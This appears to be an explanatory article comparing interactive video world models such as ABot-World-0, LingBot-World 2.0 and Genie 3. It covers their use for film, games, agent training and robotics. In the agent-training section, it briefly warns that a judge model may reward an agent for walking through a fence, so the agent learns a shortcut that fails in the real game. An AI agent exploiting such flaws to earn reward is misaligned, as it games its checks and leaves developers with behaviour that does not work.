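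A hosted model is the best place to start for people without a suitable card. In first-person tests, Genie 3 scored highest of the 12 models that Xu and colleagues compared, both overall and for memory. But it matched the key presses exactly in only 62 per cent of frames, compared with 89 per cent for LingBot-World 2.0. HappyOyster is the safer choice for third-person play. It kept a controllable character in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for Genie 3 and 54 per cent for LingBot-World 2.0. It also generates sound and lets users edit characters and scenes during a run.

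Besides walking, characters in LingBot-World 2.0 can fight, shoot arrows and cast spells, and the user can add events such as a snowstorm by typing them. A vision-language model suggests further events based on the scene, each with its own key. People can try LingBot-World 2.0 without their own hardware through two hosting services, Reactor and LingGuang, but Robbyant warns that some functions are missing there.

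ABot-World-0 makes the most sense for someone who already owns an RTX 5090 and wants long sessions, or who doesn't want to upload private pictures. Its hosted version is worth trying before buying a card.

### Film and game sketches

The lab also proposes using the model for "interactive content creation" and "game simulation". It supports this with sample runs, but reports no test in which film-makers or game designers used the model for a project.

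For film, precise camera control matters more than delay or long-run stability, because most shots last only seconds and the director can plan them in advance. Wang and colleagues set DreamX-World to turn the camera 1.5 degrees per frame, so a 30-degree pan takes 20 frames, or 1.25 seconds. The director can specify the camera's path, though the generated picture may not follow it perfectly. With ABot-World-0, the director has to hold the L key, see how far the view turns and try again. Lyra 2.0 is also an option for shots that return to the same place, if the director can wait.

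A game designer may prefer ABot-World-0 for a quick sketch of a game, which needs a character that someone can steer. The model can show how a snowy mountain pass might look and feel to walk through before anyone builds it. It can't test a puzzle that depends on a door staying open, because it doesn't store whether the door is open.

A company may be able to choose by licence alone, because AMAP CV Lab allows commercial use of ABot-World-0, while Robbyant limits LingBot-World 2.0 to non-commercial use. Robbyant also requires people who share modified versions to apply the same licence.

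### Training software agents

The lab lists "agent learning" among the uses of ABot-World-0 but reports no experiment in which an agent learned inside the model. No one else appears to have published one.

The closest evidence comes from a rival. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, trained an agent to plan routes in 3D games. They started with a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than 200,000 clips of recorded gameplay. To adapt it to *Grand Theft Auto V*, which was not in those recordings, they trained it further inside LingBot-World-Fast, a fast version of the first LingBot-World:

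1. A vision-language model looks at a scene and writes a task, such as walking to a gate.
2. The agent proposes a sequence of movements.
3. The world model generates the video that those movements would produce.
4. A vision-language model judges how well the video fulfils the task.
5. The program pairs better attempts with worse ones and trains the agent to prefer the better ones.

The agent's average error in the final position fell from 48.9 to 13.4 steps on a test set from the real game. This is good evidence that practice in generated video can carry over to another environment. However, the test compared planned routes with recorded ones, so the agent did not have to react to the game as it played. Its accuracy in choosing the general direction fell from 84.4 to 82.8 per cent, so much of the gain may come from learning how far each command moves the player.

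Feng and colleagues matched the size of each step in the world model to the game before training. LingBot-World follows camera paths, so a developer can choose the step size. ABot-World-0 determines the pace automatically based on the scene, which would make it harder to use in the same way.

ABot-World-0's main advantage would be its low cost, because it needs only one desktop graphics card. But generating a million chunks of experience would take about ten and a half days at the default speed. Long-run stability would matter little for tasks like those of Feng and colleagues, where recorded sequences average ten commands.

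The choice here should be based on physics. If a world model lets an agent walk through a fence to reach a gate, the judge may reward the shortcut, and the agent will learn a route that fails in the real game. In WorldRoamBench's first-person mechanics tests, which include collisions with walls, every open model scored below 8 out of 100. Genie 3 scored 61.5, but its one-minute limit and lack of downloadable weights make large-scale training impractical. ABot-World-0 has no published first-person score, but it fails often enough in third person that a developer would need a separate check for collisions.

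### Training and testing robots

The lab also suggests using ABot-World-0 for robotics research, but again reports no experiment. The model could at most help with navigation, because none of its eight keys controls an arm or a gripper. Amap has a separate model, ABot-PhysWorld, for handling objects. Amap Tech's *How ABot-PhysWorld Achieves Physical Consistency in Embodied Video Generation* explains that general video models often show grippers passing through objects, or objects disappearing.

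Research on other models suggests that robot control programs can be trained and tested in a world model. *DeltaWorld* (2026) describes a project in which people recorded demonstrations inside a learned simulator and used them to train several robot control programs, with no further recordings from a real robot. It also cites three projects that tested control programs in generated video and found that the programs' ranking agreed to some extent with their ranking in reality.

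*GigaWorld-1* (2026) cautions that a world model that succeeds at generating training data or providing a practice environment may not be reliable for evaluating a robot's control program. A robotics team considering ABot-World-0 should therefore first run several navigation programs in the model and on a real robot, and check whether the same ones succeed in both.
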